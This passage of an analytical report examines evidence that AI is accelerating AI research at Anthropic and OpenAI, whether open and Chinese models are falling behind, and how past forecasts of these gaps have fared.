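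But Opus 4.7 is weak evidence about what came later. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for only about seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out, which left little time for the better tool to affect a nearly finished model. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) grants that the public models alone could fit one jump followed by the old pace, but points out that the internal models METR included do not. A LessWrong user, dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. That would still be an acceleration, though a smaller one than METR's 1.9.

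*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) raises a more serious objection. OpenAI's progress on the ordinary ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then continued at a steady rate. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore come from the same improvement in reinforcement learning, a year later. This fits Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

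On this account, the frontier can seem to speed up a second time simply because a different company is leading it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company grows faster than before.

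Which explanation is right matters for a multipolar world, because rivals can copy a training technique, as they did with reasoning models within months, whereas a feedback loop gives an advantage to whoever enters it first. Anthropic's pace should now hold steady if it has merely caught up on reinforcement learning, but rise further if it has entered a feedback loop. The score of its best internal model on the company's index rose by 10.5 points between August and November 2026. The trend of 29 points a year in METR's chart would give about seven, if both sets of scores use the same scale. This slightly favours a feedback loop, but three months is a very short period to judge by.

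### Anthropic's threshold and Cotra's argument

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". METR's Ajeya Cotra explains the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the cause must plausibly be the automation of AI research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

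Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks this has already happened. METR estimates that the pace of progress has about doubled and attributes most of the increase to AI. Whether the first condition, a doubling, has been met is a close call, because METR's range includes values well below two and values above it. The second is easy to meet, since automation only has to be a plausible cause.

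Anthropic's estimates of how much its AI research had sped up were already close to a factor of two in the summer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

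Cotra also argues that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than two. Suppose that compute supplied a share $s$ of progress at the old pace and keeps growing as before. For total progress to double, progress in software must speed up by a factor of

$$\frac{2-s}{1-s}$$

The speed-up in software progress is 2.5-fold if compute supplied a third of the old progress and threefold if it supplied half, which matches the range Cotra considers reasonable. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, she uses a factor of 2 to 3. She then assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of labour, and speeding up software two- to threefold by adding labour alone takes four to nine times as much labour. Because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, she raises her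 guess to about ten times as much. She compares this to each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, which fits Cotra's figure. But Anthropic earlier estimated that doubling progress would take a roughly 40-fold increase in researchers' output. If that is right, a 12-fold speed-up would not be enough to double progress, and something besides AI labour must have helped. Such self-reports are also unreliable. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

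More objective measures of researchers' output have problems too. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. When METR (2026) ran an experiment to measure AI's effect on software developers' work, some developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most.

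Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if AI labour did double Anthropic's pace, this rules out the strongest version of the compute bottleneck, in which extra researchers achieve very little without extra chips. The arithmetic supports him. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double research input, but doubling overall progress requires a 2.5- to threefold increase in software progress. Davidson still thinks a bottleneck may appear later. He also observes that if AI did not cause the faster progress, then progress must have become easier to make, so the evidence still matters even if one doubts AI's role. He is now much more confident that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow.

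### How much of the research Claude performs

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. For the first, Anthropic uses Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

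IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic applied the scale. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned it a level. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

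The share of work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but that share does not translate directly into speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, the same work would take 74% of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, if the tasks that people still lead limit the overall pace. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw signs that this might soon change. Anthropic also relied on its own model to grade the work.

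Anthropic measured how it divided its chips between AI development and safety research from 13 to 20 July. It warned that safety research's share of the chips doesn't show how much effort goes into it, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

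### Why OpenAI's sevenfold figure is not a sevenfold speed-up

OpenAI's pretraining losses seem to show a much larger acceleration. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the company's chart of 13 models, leaving out the unreleased November model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

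The ratio is high partly because the earlier pace was slow. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that period came from reasoning and other later stages of training, which the loss figures exclude. If loss had fallen by 0.05 a year over that period, the recent pace would be only about three times as fast.

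Some of the recent drop may also come from OpenAI's earlier work. Replying to METR's calculation in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used the compute it could not exploit before. If two years of stored-up improvements appeared over six months, loss would fall four times as fast even if researchers worked at the same pace as before. gw does not claim to be certain that this happened, but calls it the explanation to beat. It does not require AI to have helped with the research, though it doesn't rule that out.

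Loss also differs from capability. OpenAI's losses show a break in trend that does not appear in two capability measures, the ECI and the MCI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation that METR researchers published on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas most benchmarks let it write at length before answering. A model that predicts better might therefore gain less than expected on benchmarks if it makes poorer use of long outputs. METR presents this as a hypothesis and gave it less review than its usual reports.

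The sevenfold figure is good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI is improving quickly again. It does not show how much of the improvement comes from more compute, better data, people's ideas or AI's own work, because any of these can lower loss. METR's estimate for Anthropic is smaller, but it is a better guide to AI's contribution because METR looked at compute and staffing as well as model scores.

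### Have followers dropped back?

If the leaders' research has sped up and the followers' has not, the followers should be falling further behind. The table compares lags from before and after the start of 2026.

| Measure | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed, Epoch AI, ties count | 3.5 months | 4 months (January to May) |
| The same gap on the ECI | 7 points | 8 points |
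| China behind the US, one-point tolerance | 7 months | Just over 6 months (28 May) |
| Best open models at release, Raschka's count | 71 days (July 2024), 130 days (January 2025) | 95 days (Kimi K3), 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Open models in cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months | 4 to 7 months (July), 6 to 7 months (October) |

None of these rows clearly shows followers falling more months behind. The one-point increase on the ECI is well within the margin of error, and the wider gap on the Artificial Analysis index in October is hard to interpret because the company had changed the index since July.

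A steady time lag is less reassuring if the leader is moving faster. Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year before the speed-up, so a follower six months behind trailed by about 7.5 points. At the recent pace of 29 points a year, the same follower would trail by more than 14. To stay the same number of points behind, it would have to cut its time lag roughly in half.

The backward-looking lag is also slow to reflect a change of pace. Suppose the leader doubles its pace from 15 to 30 points a year in October 2025, when the follower is six months behind. If the follower continues at the old pace, its lag stays at six months for the next six months, because it is still passing through scores that the leader passed through at the slower pace. The gap in points doubles over the same period.

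| Follower's response | October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speeds up | 6 months, 7.5 points | 6 months, 15 points | 9 months, 22.5 points |
| Speeds up on reaching the leader's October 2025 level | 6 months, 7.5 points | 6 months, 15 points | 6 months, 15 points |
| Speeds up at the same time as the leader | 6 months, 7.5 points | 3 months, 7.5 points | 3 months, 7.5 points |

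We therefore cannot tell from a six-month lag in spring 2026 whether the follower has started to speed up. By October, the cases are easier to tell apart. Open models were then six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and in November Kimi K3.1 Pro was only two months behind on a general index when its weights came out. These lags are evidence against the first case, but each is closer to a different one of the other two. If we used the industry-wide speed-up of 1.4 instead of 2, all three cases would be closer together.

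These comparisons also leave out unreleased models, which provide some of the best evidence of acceleration. American followers seem better positioned than Chinese ones, because OpenAI has also reported rapid recent progress and stays close to Anthropic on most indexes.

### How much AI speeds up the followers' own research

All the internal measurements in this section come from Anthropic and OpenAI, so any estimate for followers has to start from the tools they can buy or download. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, users of such tools said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. The gain in value is more relevant, because people may spend the time they save on less important tasks. These are again self-reports, and they cover technical work in general rather than research at companies like Moonshot or Z.ai.

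A follower using tools only a few months old could be at a serious disadvantage, because automation at the frontier is changing so quickly. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's work, while a company six months behind Anthropic in automating research would have had AI leading less than 1% of its work. One forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November. If a follower got the May speed-up while the leader got the November one, the leader would pull ahead each month by the amount of progress that takes half a month without AI, even if both had the same number of chips.

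Access to the same model does not give a follower the same benefit, either. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as outside users do. A large Chinese developer has far more compute than the ordinary customers in that comparison. But a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would still have to choose between running AI researchers and running the experiments they propose.

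Followers can also gain from what the leaders learn about automating research. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks some of its advantage is easy to copy. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company soon trains an AI that can replace its human researchers, China could probably steal the company's training recipe, and perhaps the weights too. A stolen recipe could help speed up a follower's research well before its own models could have, as in the last row of the table.

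## How forecasts of the gaps have fared

The third premise of the optimistic argument is a forecast that followers will stay close while AI takes over AI research. People have been forecasting AI gaps since at least 2023, and several of those forecasts can now be checked.

Many figures that people quote as forecasts are estimates of a gap's size at the time they were made. Scoring a forecast requires a date, a measure and a number, and most forecasts in this debate lack at least one of these. The table lists some forecasts that we can judge at least roughly as of 5 December 2026.

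| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Measure | What happened | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Schneider and Mittelsteadt | China might be a year or two from chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's | None given | Huawei was still far behind in 2026 | Yes, wrong |
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Open-source developers will find it much harder to compete | None given | Best open models two to five months behind at release in 2026 | Loosely, mostly wrong |
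| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Key breakthroughs will leak to China within 12 to 24 months | None given | Methods spread fast, but nobody outside knows how much leaked | No |
| November 2024 | Epoch AI | The lag of open models will probably shorten in 2025 | Mainly training compute | DeepSeek stayed close, Meta fell back | Partly right |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Best Chinese company about six months behind in mid-2026 | None given | About six months on Epoch's index and in CAISI's tests | Yes, right |
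| May 2025 | RAND | China will probably match American models in 2025 | None given | No Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 by December | Yes, wrong on Epoch's index |
| June 2026 | Doubleword | Open models' lag reaches zero around 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 93 days on a related index | Yes, wrong |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 will score 156 to 157 | Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 157.3 | Yes, very close |

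### Forecasts from 2024 and 2025

In his essay series Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner observed that the leading labs had stopped publishing their best ideas. He expected their methods to diverge and open-source developers to struggle. He initially seemed right, since OpenAI's first reasoning models reopened the gap that Llama 3.1 405B had closed on Epoch's scores. But DeepSeek released R1 only 130 days later, so secrecy didn't keep the gap open for long.

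His forecast about leaks ran until June 2026. Chinese developers had learned to build reasoning models within months, but they could have learned much of this from published papers and from using American models. Successful spies have no reason to reveal what they did, so we may never know whether the forecast was right.

In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest open models trailed the largest closed ones by about 15 months in training compute. It expected the lag to shorten in 2025 if Meta released a much larger Llama 4 with open weights. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was about seven months behind the frontier on the ECI when it came out in April 2025, and DeepSeek kept open models close to the frontier using far less compute than Meta had used for Llama 3.1. Open models stayed competitive, but for a different reason from the one Epoch gave, so their performance is little evidence of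 whether the lag in compute shortened.

*AI 2027* made the most accurate forecast, describing a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, as about six months behind its American rival in mid-2026. Epoch's scores showed a lag of just over six months on 28 May, and CAISI found the same lag for GLM-5.2 in June. The average lag since 2023 was seven months, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly as accurate.

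In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, graded its predictions for 2025. They found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They didn't grade the six-month gap, which the scenario placed in 2026. A forecast can overestimate the speed of frontier progress and still be right about the gap, because the gap only compares two developers.

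### Extending a short trend

Doubleword's forecast is the most precise in the table. Jamie Dborin, Doubleword's founder, calculated the lag on the Artificial Analysis index month by month and found that it had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. His line of best fit reached zero around 3 December 2026.

Dborin himself put little trust in the December date, and the post that announced it also contained the best evidence against it. He repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks, and the average lag across them was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the others had grown moderately.

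On the day itself, Raschka found a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index. Dborin used the Intelligence Index, but the lag there was probably also at least three months. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index. If that is a comparison with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 in November, K3.1 Pro scored 53 or 54. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, had already scored higher in October, with 57 on version 5 of the index.

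The line should have looked doubtful. For a lag to fall from ten months to zero in two years, open developers have to cover about 1.4 months of the frontier's progress every month, and continuing at that rate would then put them in the lead. But part of a follower's speed comes from copying, and there is less left to copy as the follower gets closer.

Assuming no change would have worked better here too. GLM-5.2, the leading open model when Dborin wrote, lagged by 3.4 months (about 103 days) at release on the Artificial Analysis index. That is only ten days from Raschka's count, but part of the agreement is luck, because the two figures come from different indexes and different points in the release cycle.

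Others made the same forecast less carefully. NDTV quoted Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, as saying that the gap was "collapsing exponentially", from ten months to four, and that "soon there won't be a gap at all". But an exponential decline never reaches zero. If the gap keeps shrinking by the same factor, it falls from four months to 1.6 and then to 0.64. Nobody can score the prediction, because "soon" has no date.

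Some published figures contain a forecast that their publisher never made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's time horizons and found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones. The horizon was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up after

$$\frac{\log_2 1.74}{\frac{1}{3.9}-\frac{1}{5.5}}\approx\frac{0.80}{0.075}\approx 10.7\ \text{months}$$

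The top of the fraction is the gap in doublings, and the bottom is the number of doublings open models gain on closed ones each month. The two lines would therefore cross around the summer of 2027. Doubleword's date is a reason to treat this one with caution, because small errors in either doubling time would move the crossing by months or remove it.

### Switching measures

In May 2026, Dario Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios compared this estimate with the launch of Kimi K3 ten weeks later and concluded that any American lead can shrink quickly. But K3 had come close to the American models on general and coding benchmarks, whereas Amodei was talking about cyber capabilities. The British and American testing institutes examined K3's cyber skills and placed it well below the best American models.

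The cyber evidence supports only the lower part of Amodei's estimated range. AISI's figures for open models from 2025 were close to his estimate, but the later measurements by AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI were all between four and seven months.

He may instead have meant that China would need six to 12 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. That would mean a match between October 2026 and April 2027. In August, a little over four months after the announcement, Anthropic's researchers likened the abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to those of Mythos Preview. If similar abilities count as a match, China caught up sooner than he forecast, but the question is still open if GLM-5.3 does the same kind of work less well.

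Even a single index can mislead when its version changes. In July, Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's K3 a score of 57 on version 4.1 of its index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the newer model 55 on version 4.3.2. The score is lower because the new version uses a different set of tests, not because the model got worse.

Whether RAND's forecast was right also depends on the measure. It fails on Epoch's index, but in the spring of 2026 Stanford's AI Index described the gap between the two countries as effectively closed, and by that standard RAND was only a few months early. K3.1 Pro had reached the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's count, but on a coding test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, with 60 tasks that require a senior engineer's judgment, it scored 16.7% and Fable 5.1 scored 32.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, so the test doesn't simply separate American models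 from Chinese ones. A summer forecast that Moonshot would match Fable 5.1 by November could be right or wrong, depending on the test.

### Reading one release as a change of trend

K3 changed many people's estimates within days. 观察者网's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese summary of American coverage, quotes Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of Arena. He said people used to put open models six to nine months behind, but the gap might now be two or three months. The same week, an unnamed Anthropic executive had put the company's technology six to 12 months ahead of its Chinese competitors.

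Stoica's new figure was reasonable for K3 on its first day. Raschka later estimated that K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released. But Stoica's new figure describes the gap at a launch, while his old one described it on a typical day. Llama 3.1 405B had been even closer to the frontier at its release two years earlier, and open models did not stay that close. On the ECI, K3 was within the margin of error of the existing trend for Chinese models.

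Headlines went further, with Axios writing that China had "erased" the American lead. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". That might mean the gap would be only weeks long, which fits K3's gap of five to seven weeks on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, or that it would shrink over the following weeks, which did not clearly happen.

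By 1 September, Mozilla was reporting that open models were only five ECI points behind, compared with Epoch's average of eight points earlier in the year. Mozilla rightly did not call this a new trend, writing that "the gap resets every release cycle".

The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has a better procedure for testing its prediction about a Chinese lab taking the lead. It tracks Chinese models on Arena's ranking and on Artificial Analysis, then checks whether an apparent win holds across coding, reasoning and tests that use images. As of its last update, Chinese models had reached Arena's overall top five, but none had taken and held first place. K3's win in July was only in front-end code, so it would not pass the report's check.

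### Export controls and the nine-month projection

Supporters of American export controls have long predicted that a shortage of chips would make China fall further behind. So far, China has fallen further behind in chips but not in models. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) cited a projection that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet the Chinese lag on the ECI fell from 14 months in May 2024 to just over six in May 2026.

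Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese companies got around the controls by exploiting loopholes and distilling American models. Reuters also reported that distillation could undercut the controls. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the prediction hard to refute, because someone can always blame another loophole if the lag doesn't grow. A fairer test would require forecasters to state in advance how much chip access they expect China to have and how large the lag should then be.

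The American rule of 19 November 2026 on overseas data centres comes closer to such a test. According to The Business Times, people familiar with Moonshot expect the usual gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If a company is two months behind on the day of each release and releases every six months, its lag grows from two months to eight between releases and averages five. If it releases every 12 months, its lag grows from two months to 14 and averages eight. The lag for China as a whole would grow less, because other companies release models in between. Z.ai, whose large GLM-5.5 is late, still released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times that size.

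A widely repeated figure from that month is harder to assess. The headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) said that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months" because of export controls, the distillation crackdown and other factors. It gave no forecaster, measure or starting date. The figure may come from the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot that Reuters had reported a day earlier, or from the CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027, but both are guesses.

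It is also unclear whether the nine months are the whole lag or an addition to it. A total lag of nine months would be only about a month longer than the one CAISI had already measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. Nine months added to the usual six would be the longest lag Epoch has recorded. By Raschka's count, the lag of open models will reach nine months in early June 2027 if nobody publishes better open weights before then, so a long pause between releases would be enough to make the forecast true if it means the total lag.

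### Forecasts that are still open

The ranges in this table are 90% ranges.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Moonshot reaches Mythos Preview's level on 23 December 2026 (7 November to 22 February) | ECI of 161 | Open |
| scaling01 | Z.ai reaches it on 31 December 2026 (24 October to 21 April) | ECI of 161 | Open, flagship delayed |
| scaling01 | Leading Chinese models as a group reach it on 7 March 2027 (28 December to 18 June) | ECI of 161 | Open |
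| scaling01 | Moonshot overtakes Anthropic in February 2027 | Artificial Analysis index | Open, Moonshot well behind |
| People familiar with Moonshot | 12 months or more between major releases if it loses all overseas compute | Release dates | Open |
| Ahmed | Chinese models up to nine months behind | Not stated in the headline | Too vague to score |
| Anthropic | A lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible by 2028 if the United States acts | "Frontier capabilities" | Open |
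| Anthropic | China is competitive near the frontier in 2028 if it does not | Same | Open |

Scaling01's first three projections can't all be right. A country reaches a given score as soon as its first company does, so if Moonshot reaches 161 in December, China does as well, and the central date in March is too late. The dates differ because he fitted separate lines to different sets of models, so they are better understood as the results of competing methods than as three forecasts.

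Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot unveiled on 23 October, was the company's first chance to reach an ECI of 161. Scaling01 made his projection when K3 had only a preliminary score of 155.5. Starting from the official 157.3 and adding Moonshot's 13.8 points a year gives a date of about 22 October, the day before the launch and two weeks before his range begins. It is therefore quite possible that Moonshot reached 161 earlier than he projected. A revision of under two points can move a projection like this by weeks.

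K3.1 Pro beat Claude Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview, on Raschka's index. This doesn't confirm the projection, because K3 was much further behind on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis index, and its successor may be too. An ECI score for K3.1 Pro is needed to tell whether it reached 161.

His other guesses about K3 show that informed outsiders can forecast a score closely over a short period. Before Epoch had tested the model, his online community expected 158 to 159, a commentator called Teortaxes said 157 to 158, and his own formula gave 158.3 (with an 80% range of 154.5 to 162.0). All three forecasts were within two points of the official score. But two points is about seven weeks of progress at the frontier, so even a good guess at a score leaves a wide range for the lag.

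Anthropic's two scenarios are conditional, and either could prove wrong. The first would fail if the United States tightened its controls, stopped most distillation and still led by only six months in 2028. The second would fail if Washington did nothing and the lead grew anyway. The November chip rule and the new safeguards against distillation are partial steps, so actual conditions may fall between those the two scenarios assume. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises the company for asserting its beliefs with unfounded confidence and ignoring evidence against them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its Chinese competitors progressing more slowly.

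The upper end of Anthropic's range is less likely than it sounds. A backward-looking lag can grow by at most one month per month, and only if the follower makes no progress. Starting from six months in December 2026, the lag could not exceed 19 months at the start of 2028. To reach 24 months by the end of that year, Chinese developers would have to cover only seven months of the frontier's progress in 25 months. For the lag to reach 12 months by then, they would only have to slow to about three-quarters of the frontier's pace.

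These forecasts also assume that the American companies keep going at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would be if these companies deliberately slowed down to work on safety. They divide China's capabilities into those it develops with its own chips, talent and data, and those it gets from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If a large share comes from the United States, an American slowdown would also slow China, and the gap should close more gradually than the current lag suggests.

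In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports his group's estimate that Anthropic's decision to delay a pretraining run by six weeks will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic may therefore lose much less than six weeks of its lead. Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland's group expects such a rule to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If only American companies followed it and Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-month American lead would shrink by about a third.
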